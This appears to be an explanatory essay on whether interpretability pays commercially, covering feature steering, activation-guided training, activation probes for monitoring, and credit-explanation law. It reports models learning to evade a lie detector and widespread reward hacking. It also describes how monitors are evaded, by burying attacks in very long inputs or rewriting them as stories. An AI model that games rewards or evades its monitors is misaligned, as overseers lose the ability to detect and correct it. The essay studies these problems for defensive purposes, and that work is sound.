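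Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects of steering the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's score on a general knowledge test held up between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply beyond that range. Even between −5 and 5, some features had unexpected effects. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature for immigration itself changed them by about 4%. These surprises occur because researchers label a feature by the text that activates it, which need not match what the feature does when turned up.

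Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without lowering the model's accuracy on the bias test. But in some preliminary experiments, rewording the prompt was about as precise as steering.

### Golden Gate Claude and Ember

Golden Gate Claude shows both why steering was appealing and why it was hard to sell. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had neither asked the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it, and called the change "precise" and "surgical". The company kept the model online for 24 hours as a research demonstration.

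There was no practical need for a chatbot that constantly brings up a bridge, and a one-sentence instruction could have produced the same behaviour. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to build a similar model from an open Llama model, using the Eiffel Tower instead. Careful tuning made the steering work better than earlier tests would suggest, but a direct instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) still worked better.

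Goodfire tried to turn the same technique into a business. In December 2024 it launched Ember, a paid service that let programmers search for features inside two open Llama models and turn them up or down. Goodfire named the Japanese company Rakuten and the AI safety firms Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the early users. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, from November 2024, makes the sales argument that programmers can adjust a feature by degrees, whereas a prompt either asks for concise answers or doesn't. A firm with ten kinds of customer could therefore keep one prompt and adjust the features for each, without any training data.

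Ember included a tool called Auto Steer, which chose the features and their strengths from a short description. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 14 descriptions on 171 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. Auto Steer changed the models' behaviour, but it also cut accuracy from 66% to 46% on the smaller Llama model and from 87% to 73% on the larger one, roughly doubling the larger model's errors. Simple prompting had a modest effect on behaviour and did not affect accuracy, so most businesses would choose it over Auto Steer.

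Goodfire also offered Ember as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The defence was to detect the attack and then turn up the model's feature for refusing, which Goodfire said did not affect performance. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that turning up refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on unrelated tasks, even when the input was harmless. Steering only after detecting an attack should avoid most of that damage. But a firm that has detected an attack can decline to answer without steering the model, so most of the benefit of this scheme comes from the detection.

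By February 2026 Goodfire had stopped supporting its feature-steering demo and programming interface. It would have had little reason to drop them if paying customers had been using them instead of prompts and fine-tuning, though startups retire products for many reasons.

### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

The most useful evidence on steering comes from a benchmark that put it in direct competition with ordinary methods. For Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, the task was to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, where the last figure gives the number of weights in billions. Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (*C*), how well it followed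 the instruction (*I*) and how fluent it was (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

and it is zero if any of the three marks is zero. An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. An answer that talks beautifully about the bridge and ignores the question gets nothing. This suits a commercial comparison, because a customer would judge the answer in much the same way.

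The average scores at layer 20 of each model were as follows.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.714 | Not run |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | A small set of added weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction | Activations | 0.509 | 0.630 |
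| Difference between averages | Activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The sparse autoencoders came last here even though the concepts were taken from their list of features. Prompting scored almost 50% higher on the larger model, while steering with features scored about the same, so the gap between them widened. The activations were far more useful for detecting concepts than for inserting them, which matters for monitoring.

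Defenders of sparse autoencoders fairly complained that an AI model had written the feature labels, often badly, so a feature could fail the test because its label was wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They also chose the best steering strength for each feature. On several forums' topics, the features then steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which was a big improvement but still not as good as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

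In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on AxBench, trained better directions by making the model favour answers with the concept over answers without it. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised the score to 0.892, much closer to prompting's 1.075. On the newer and larger Gemma 3 27B, it reached 1.269, against 1.547 for prompting.

In May 2026 a steering method finally beat prompting. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attached a small network to the model. The network takes an English description of a concept and moves each activation in three steps, recomputing the direction at each step. It was trained on about 16,000 concepts, and the version for the 9B model had 255 million weights. On concepts absent from its training, the method scored 1.015 on the 2B model, against 0.762 for prompting. On the 9B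 model the lead was smaller, at 1.113 against 1.091. This method is closer to training a second model to operate the first than to finding a concept inside a model and amplifying it, so its success is weak evidence that understanding a model helps to control it.

Even this lead depends on a score that leaves out some kinds of damage to the model. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models. They measured damage as an average of eleven kinds, including lost knowledge, worse mathematics and greater social bias. Some methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but no steering method did so without causing more damage overall. One of the strongest methods imitates a prompt's effect on the activations. Jin and colleagues' method also lost more than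 half its effect on the 2B model when Yang and colleagues switched from English to four other languages, while prompting lost none.

Steering seems to have an advantage for qualities that are hard to put into words. Xenos and colleagues' filtered direction did worse than prompting on AxBench but better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. On a Llama model, it scored 80.3 out of 100 for truthfulness, against 58.7 for prompting and 51.8 with no intervention. Several of the researchers work at Tavus, and a company that wanted an AI character to stay cheerful might prefer adjusting the strength of a direction to describing the behaviour in a prompt. But the prompts they compared against were short, and one was evidently bad, since it lowered Gemma's truthfulness score from 79.5 to 71.9. A better prompt might have closed much of the gap.

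The other, more convincing advantage of steering is that users have a harder time overriding a change to a model's activations than instructions in its prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave models 20 rules about what to avoid, then attacked them with messages telling them to ignore the rules. On Gemma 3 27B, a rule in the prompt scored at most 0.275 out of 2, while a steering direction scored 0.734. Prompts held up worse in larger models because those models follow instructions better, including instructions to disregard earlier ones. Without an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering did. Steering could therefore be useful as a backstop in products that people try to subvert.

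All these comparisons used small open models far behind the ones companies now sell, and they give little reason to expect steering to catch up as models improve. A business that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic also can't steer it unless the developer provides access to the activations, though it can rewrite its prompt at any time.

### Using activations to guide training

Steering has to be applied every time the model runs, whereas training changes the weights once, so the customer gets an ordinary model with nothing attached. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tried to use directions for character traits to keep training from giving a model unwanted ones. They gave an AI model the name and a short description of a trait, such as malice, flattery or making things up, and it wrote prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged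 it. The direction was again the difference between the average activations with and without the trait.

They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on data that tended to instil these traits. Subtracting the direction afterwards weakened the trait but also damaged the model's general ability, as steering often does. Adding the direction during training worked better. If the data reward malicious answers and the added direction already makes the model malicious, training changes the weights less to produce malice. The developers then remove the direction, which removes most of the malice. Models trained this way kept most of their performance on MMLU.

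Steering a model during training is a much better use of the technique than giving customers a dial, because the side effects end when training does. But inoculation prompting works on the same principle and needs only a sentence that asks for the unwanted trait. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments on weakened safeguards, a penalty based on readings from inside the model worked better than inoculation prompting. That penalty is a different white-box method from persona vectors, so the result doesn't settle whether persona vectors are worth the extra work.

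Goodfire has used readings of a model's activations as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. Invented facts are hard to train away with reinforcement learning because somebody has to check every claim in every answer. A probe can roughly check claims from the activations alone, which often differ between claims the model has good grounds for and claims it is making up.

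Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced a funding round in February 2026, says that the company cut a model's hallucinations by half this way. *Features as Rewards*, a technical paper by Prasad and colleagues from the same month, describes the work, which used Gemma 3 12B, another of Google's open models. One set of probes picked out claims that were probably false, and the model learned to retract or correct them. Other probes supplied the reward for doing this well. The resulting system was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model, and its scores on standard benchmarks held steady.

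This may be the strongest evidence so far that interpretability can improve a product. It addresses a fault that customers constantly complain about, and it didn't make the model less capable. But the 58% improvement is relative to a model that had received no such training. The method's commercial value depends on how much it improves on training with rewards from a strong AI model that looks up each claim. That alternative would be slower and more expensive, but leading laboratories have plenty of computing power and may think the accuracy worth paying for. The probes also flag claims that need correction while the model is answering, so a customer who wants the full benefit has to run them too.

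Goodfire's commercial plans have moved in the same direction. In April 2026 it introduced Silico, which is for changing models' behaviour, monitoring them and debugging their training data. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of programming interfaces, describes Silico as the platform where the company is consolidating its interpretability work. Ember offered ordinary programmers an alternative to writing prompts. Silico is for model developers, who would otherwise train models without seeing what happens inside them. There are fewer of these customers, but they can't solve this problem by writing better prompts.

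### Whether training spoils the instrument

Amodei's warning against training on interpretability readings applies directly to this work. Suppose a probe detects lies and training penalises every answer it flags. The model can avoid the penalty either by ceasing to lie or by lying in a way that produces activations the probe doesn't recognise. The penalty alone doesn't distinguish between the two, so if the second is easier for the training algorithm to reach, the developers end up with a dishonest model and a probe that misses its lies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" for this reason.

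Training a model with a lie detector can teach it to evade the detector, but this doesn't always happen. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models using a detector that read the models' activations. In some runs the models learned to evade it and deceived more than 85% of the time, while in others they became honest. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a larger share of lies and when the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. A company could in principle measure both before relying on such a detector.

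Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, set out the company's approach in *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI* (February 2026). He wants developers to choose what a model learns from its data instead of finding out afterwards, and he treats the corruption of interpretability tools as a risk to manage through careful design. Goodfire took one such precaution in its work on hallucinations by running the probes that supply the reward on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the answers from the model being trained. Training can therefore raise the reward only by changing what the model writes, not by rearranging its activations.

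This is a good but partial precaution. The model might still learn to phrase falsehoods in ways that the frozen copy classifies as true. The frozen copy mostly protects the chance of getting a trustworthy reading of the new model later, since nothing in the training rewards that model for hiding its internal reasoning.

Some people on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, criticised the essay as a plan to do exactly what they had warned against. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that it was reasonable to *research* the use of internals in training. He said that safety researchers, himself included, had been doing so for some time, and that it might be very useful. He did not know whether using it on leading models would do more good than harm.

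Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different faults in mind. With hallucinations, a company can check a sample of answers against the facts, so it will find out if the probes have stopped working. But if a model hides its aims, the internal reading may be the only check, and a company that trains on it may be unable to tell when it has become unreliable. Keeping some tools out of training would help, but all such tools read the same activations, so training against one may weaken the others. Managers will also be tempted to train with a reserved tool if it could fix a fault in their product.

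### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Interpretability has also influenced how people design models. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic published a study of *induction heads*, small parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harriet Vane" appears in a story and "Harriet" appears again later, an induction head uses the first mention to raise the probability that "Vane" comes next. The researchers argued that induction heads explain much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

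Induction heads depend on attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each piece of text with the earlier ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long documents take a lot of computation. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted a design that needed less computation, and used induction heads to work out why existing designs of this kind were worse at language. They tested small models on two artificial tasks, one of which required recalling what had followed a particular symbol earlier in a sequence. An existing design did this about 36% of the time, while attention always did. They then built a new component, H3, which could store a symbol and compare it with later ones, and it scored 100%. On real text, H3 came close to a standard model, and a version that kept two layers of attention did slightly better than the standard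 model.

Hyena, a 2023 design from an overlapping group, removed attention entirely. It matched standard models of modest size with about 20% less computing power for training, and was much faster on very long texts. In both projects, the designers used interpretability to choose which ability to test for, then used ordinary black-box tests to check whether they had succeeded. Interpretability was not the only basis for that choice, because researchers had used similar recall tasks for years before anyone described an induction head.

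This line of research did reach products. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, is based on Hyena's successors. H3 led to Mamba, a design that companies including AI21, IBM and Nvidia have combined with attention in models they release. There is no public evidence that Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini uses any of this work, though their developers keep most details of their designs secret. Anthropic paid for much of the research on induction heads, but the best-documented commercial benefits went to other firms. Some safety researchers see a further drawback in such cases, because the same insights may speed up the development of more powerful AI.

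## Monitoring models in use at lower cost

Monitoring only requires detecting concepts, the task in AxBench for which activations worked better. Companies monitor their models to catch people who want help with crimes, private data in the wrong place, and AI agents that cheat or attack other systems. The usual monitor is another AI model that reads the conversation. The company pays to run it on every exchange, although nearly all are harmless.

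Monitoring can be expensive. OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a reviewer model. A company that pays for its own monitoring keeps any savings, so internal monitoring is the easiest place to measure whether white-box methods are cheaper than black-box ones.

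### Why a probe costs so little

A model computes activations to answer, and the servers normally discard them afterwards. A probe reuses them, so it adds one small calculation to work the company has already paid for. A second model used as a monitor has to process the whole text and compute its own activations.

The simplest version is the *linear probe*. If a text has *n* tokens and *x*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, the score is

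*s* = *b* + (*w* · *x*₁ + *w* · *x*₂ + … + *w* · *x*ₙ) / *n*

where *w* is a list of numbers as long as an activation and *b* is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability, and the monitor raises an alarm when the probability passes a chosen threshold. MacDiarmid and colleagues got their *w* by subtracting one average activation from another. Engineers who build monitors more often train it. They run labelled harmful and harmless texts through the model and adjust *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model itself doesn't change.

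In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate how much computation a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs, taking the model to have 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each activation. A probe that reads every layer does one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes needed about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models that were about as accurate.

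These figures cover only the cost of running a probe. A developer also needs labelled examples, and has to train new probes for each new model because a probe trained on one model's activations does not fit another's. Collecting the activations can also take engineering work. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company had to modify the software that runs a model with a trillion weights to collect its activations. A large developer can spread such costs over billions of exchanges, while a small firm may find it cheaper to pay for a second model.

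### Attacks buried in long inputs

Google DeepMind has put probes into the public version of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they look a lot like the questions that security professionals and students ask every day.

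Long inputs were the team's biggest difficulty. A linear probe averages its scores over the whole text, so a short attack inside a long document hardly affects the result. Suppose each token of an attack scores 4, each harmless token scores −1, and the alarm sounds when the average is above 0. A 400-token prompt that is half attack averages 1.5 and sets off the alarm. If the attacker pastes the same 200 attack tokens into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is about −0.999 and the alarm doesn't sound. In tests with inputs of up to about a million tokens, the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks.

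To fix this, a probe can react to the most suspicious passage instead of the average, but then it raises more false alarms, because a long text contains many passages and one of them may well look suspicious by chance. One such probe missed fewer than 2% of the long attacks, but it flagged 14% of harmless long inputs and 75% of harmless conversations about security, which is too many for any company to use it.

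As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that processes ten tokens at a time, gives more weight to the most relevant ones, and takes the highest result anywhere in the text. It missed 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long inputs. It needed only short texts for training. Training another design directly on long texts also worked, but cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit into the chips' memory.

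For a black-box comparison, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, read each request. They combined the error rates into one figure, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash did slightly better on this measure, at 2.04% against 2.64% for the selected probe, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The probe missed 2% of attacks that used published jailbreaks, while Flash missed 9%. But when another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. So a white-box monitor isn't always harder to evade, even though the attacker can't see the activations.

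Combining the probe with Flash gave the best results. The system uses the probe's score alone when it is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Flash. One such combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the gain in accuracy may not be real, but the saving would be worthwhile even without it.

### How much of the saving comes from the probe

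Anthropic also screens in two stages. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of such a system as

total cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap first check, *c*₂ is the cost of the expensive second one, and *f* is the fraction of harmless traffic that the first check passes on. They ignore harmful traffic because there is so little of it. A probe brings *c*₁ close to zero, so nearly all the remaining cost depends on how often it sends harmless conversations for a second look.

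Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers" were separate language models that screened conversations for dangerous material, chiefly about weapons. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says they raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The new system, published in January 2026, adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. A probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a language model trained for screening. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the language model's.

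Interpretability accounts for only part of the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a two-stage system without a probe, in which a small language model screened for a larger one. If the old system's computing cost is 100, that version cost 27.8 and the version with the probe cost 3.5. Two-stage screening, newer models and better software therefore cut the cost by a factor of 3.6 without using activations, and the probe cut it by a further factor of 8.

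A company that spends $100 million a year on running a model would have paid about $23.7 million for the old classifiers, $6.6 million for the two-stage system without a probe, and $0.8 million for the system with one. These figures are rough because the percentages depend on which model the classifiers protect. By this estimate, the probe saves about $5.8 million a year, which is a quarter of the total saving but still enough to pay quite a few researchers.

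The probe contributed even less to the fall in false refusals, because the rate had already fallen before the probe was added. In the paper's comparison, the two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036% of real traffic, and the one with a probe refused 0.050%. The systems protected different Claude models, so the probe may not explain the difference.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Users of Rakuten's AI agents write messages that contain names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, and the company wanted to remove these before passing the messages on. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a monitor that runs a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, on every message and reads that model's activations through a sparse autoencoder. Rakuten put the monitor into use, and Goodfire calls it the first known business use of sparse autoencoders as a safeguard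 on a language model.

Computing the activations adds a cost here, because the separate model would not otherwise have processed the message. But that model is small, so the monitor costs about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1 for similar accuracy. Goodfire also compared the probe with prompting the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find the personal data. It measured both by F1 score, which combines the share of personal data found with the share of alarms that are correct. The probe scored 96% and the prompted model scored 51%, so the model's activations evidently contained information that was missing from its answers.

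But prompting a small model was a weak baseline. Goodfire also trained an ordinary text classifier for the same job, based on DeBERTa, a considerably smaller model. The classifier found about as many items as the probe when a detection had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, and more when a partial match was enough. This black-box method would probably have been even cheaper than the probe.

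Goodfire acknowledges that in some contexts a company shouldn't use probes. It argues for them because they are flexible. Once the separate model is running, a company can add a probe for another kind of data at almost no extra cost and without disturbing the existing ones. To add a category to a trained classifier, the company has to retrain it and check that it hasn't become worse at its old tasks, or run a second classifier alongside it. A business with one fixed rule should therefore probably train a classifier, while one with dozens of changing rules has a reason to buy from Goodfire. Rakuten's purchase is good evidence that such customers exist, but not that the white-box method was the cheapest way to meet its needs.

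### Rare attacks and false alarms

The largest reported saving comes from monitors that Goodfire built in October 2026 for Kimi K3, one of the most capable open models. They reportedly catch 93% of malicious hacking sessions and cost about $185 per million exchanges, while having a language model read the same million exchanges costs about $200,000. If these figures hold up, the monitors are about a thousand times cheaper.

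They followed similar work on *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found this behaviour in 50 to 96% of attempts across three open models, including Kimi K3, and three common tests of AI agents. Its probes detected some cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning missed. According to the post, Anthropic's investigation of its security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. At 20 cents each, having a language model read them would cost about $96 million.

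The usefulness of a monitor that detects 93% of attacks also depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms and how many real attacks there are. Suppose that a company handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its probe catches 93% of these, the rate Goodfire reported, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A full review by a language model is always right and costs $0.20 per session, a figure derived from the reported $200,000. The other numbers are assumptions, but the false-alarm rate is at least plausible, since Kramár and colleagues' selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests.

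The probe catches 93 malicious sessions and misses 7. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is 9,999. More than 99% of its 10,092 alarms are therefore false, so a company that blocked every flagged session would mostly turn away innocent customers. The alarms are still very useful as a list of sessions to review, because reviewing them all costs about $2,018, while reviewing every session costs $200,000.

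A fair test also compares the probe with a cheap black-box monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe did about as well as a trained classifier 2% of the size of the model it monitored. The comparison therefore assumes that a small language model can screen the sessions as accurately as the probe, for 2% of the cost of a full review. The table adds $185 for running the probe, assuming that each session is a single exchange.

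| What the company does | Full reviews | Total cost | Malicious sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every session | 1,000,000 | $200,000 | 100 |
| Reviews a random sample | 10,092 | $2,018 | About 1 |
| Screens with a small language model, then reviews | 10,092 | $6,018 | 93 |
| Screens with a probe, then reviews | 10,092 | $2,203 | 93 |

The probe saves almost $198,000 compared with reviewing everything, but only about $3,800 compared with the small language model. As with Anthropic's classifiers, a company can get much of the saving by screening first, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. The probe's extra saving is still worth having for a company with a billion sessions, where it comes to $3.8 million.

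False alarms affect the total cost of monitoring more than the cost of running the probe does. If the probe wrongly flagged 5% of harmless sessions, the reviews would cost about $10,000, compared with about $220 at 0.1%. A developer who wants a cheaper monitor should therefore try to reduce false alarms, even if that makes the probe several times more expensive to run.

The example also shows when a company should not rely on a probe. Reviewing everything would catch the last 7 malicious sessions for about $198,000 more, or about $28,000 each. That is well worth paying if a missed session means a break-in at a hospital, but not if it means some spam. However, the company will compare the $28,000 with its own expected loss, which may be much smaller than the hospital's.

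### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

The Gemini and Claude probes use activations directly, not features from a sparse autoencoder. In principle, if each feature corresponds to a concept, a classifier that uses features should need fewer training examples and handle unfamiliar text better than one that uses raw activations, which mix concepts together.

Two studies from early 2025 undermined this hope. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., February 2025) found that classifiers trained on features do not usually outperform classifiers trained on the activations themselves. In March, a Google DeepMind team reported that feature-based classifiers did worse on data unlike their training examples, where they had been expected to do better. The team said it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Goodfire, which has reason to defend the technique, cites both studies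 and says it was surprised when its own features did better at Rakuten.

One likely reason for the poor results is that a sparse autoencoder only approximates an activation, so a classifier that uses its features cannot recover the information the autoencoder leaves out. A plain probe can use any direction in the activation, including one that no feature matches.

The Rakuten result is an exception, and Goodfire offers several possible explanations. Rakuten's users wrote in Japanese as well as English. The probes had to learn from invented messages because the company would not train them on customers' private data. The probes also had to judge each token separately, whereas the earlier studies had classified whole prompts. Goodfire's sparse autoencoder had fewer features for its model's size than most in earlier work, which may have helped it generalise. On English text alone, the features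 had no advantage. Notes to an interview with Goodfire staff on the podcast Latent Space list personal data among the tasks where features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

A firm that wants a monitor should therefore try a plain probe first and pay for a sparse autoencoder only if the probe fails on real traffic. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) likewise treats the linear probe as the baseline that other methods have to beat. It also examines describing the monitoring task to the model in words and then probing the resulting activations. This saves less, because the model has to process the extra words. When Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried a version of this method, they estimated that it took about 3% of the computation used by the guarded model, against about 0.1% for a plain probe. Despite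 the extra computation, it performed only about as well as their best plain probe.

### Whether a working probe counts as understanding

A company can use a probe to detect that a conversation is probably dangerous without learning anything about how the model works. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a university course page, makes the standard objection that a probe shows that someone can extract information from the activations, not that the model uses it. The title of Goodfire's post on reward hacking claims more than a probe can show, because a signal that accompanies cheating may play no part in the model's decision to cheat.

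A probe may also detect something simpler than its name suggests. In a post about the high-stakes probes, the researchers report that one flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit", while jokes about serious subjects made it less likely to respond. The probe had evidently learned to react partly to alarming words and a serious tone, which usually but not always accompany high stakes.

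Goodfire tried to rule this out for reward hacking. It found a direction using simple artificial examples of code, then looked for the internet texts that activated that direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither text is code, so the direction probably tracks a general idea of gaming a test. This is a modest discovery about the model, and it gives engineers some reason to expect the probe to work on forms of cheating missing from the training examples.

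Most of the commercial successes did not depend on discoveries of this kind. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept whichever did best on a separate set of examples. They also used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to search for better designs, and one of its probes did about as well as their own. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues got their best results by retraining only the last layer of the model as a classifier, which reused all the earlier computation. It did slightly better than a separate classifier that cost about a quarter as much as the model. These systems are cheap because they reuse work the model has already done, which doesn't require anyone to know what the activations mean.

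How far these results support the wider commercial case depends partly on whether probing counts as understanding a model. Probes are interpretability on a broad definition, because they use a model's activations to learn something about it. The results are good evidence that using a model's internals can make a product cheaper to run, but they do little to show that a company should pay for mechanistic interpretability. Linear probes date from 2016, long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude, and a company could have built most of these monitors with them, given good training data and careful engineering.

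Understanding how a monitor works would be worth more to a company if the monitor might fail without anyone noticing. Kramár and colleagues found the averaging probe's weakness because they thought to test it on long inputs. A team that knows only a probe's test scores has to anticipate each change in how customers use the model, such as a move to longer inputs, or wait for an attack to get through.

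## Customers who pay for explanations and discoveries

Customers can benefit from a well-debugged or cheaply monitored model without knowing how it works, but some might pay for the understanding itself. Lenders have to give people reasons for refusing them credit, and they spend money on explanations. But the law requires less of them than Amodei's mortgage example suggests, and they can usually comply without studying a language model's activations. Scientists, who want to know what a model has learned about disease or DNA, have a better reason to look inside it, although the best-known discovery so far rests on a test of only 25 people.

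### What the law requires of a lender

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses a consumer must give the main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, explains in its *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must match the factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant can't see why a factor, such as the age of a car, is relevant. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved house too recently.

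In 2022 the CFPB applied this rule to AI in a circular, saying that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). The agency withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders must still give reasons because the Act and the regulation require it. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, notes that the CFPB didn't dispute the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice.

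Bank supervisors have added little to the demand for explanations. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on models together with two other agencies. The revised guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI and sets no enforceable standards. In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use "super intelligence", its new term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions but creates no new expectations for banks.

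Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027, when banks will have to disclose that they use AI, show customers they refuse all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A bank can do all of this with good records of what it fed into the model.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Act's duties for such systems include ones on risk management, data quality and transparency, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems that reach the market before then will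 be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. Lenders therefore have a reason to buy early instead of waiting for a more interpretable product.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, but the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed sections.

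European data protection law already gives some people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused someone in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a person in this position can demand to know how the procedure used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work that out with a black-box method, by changing the inputs and running the model again.

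### Which explanations are good enough

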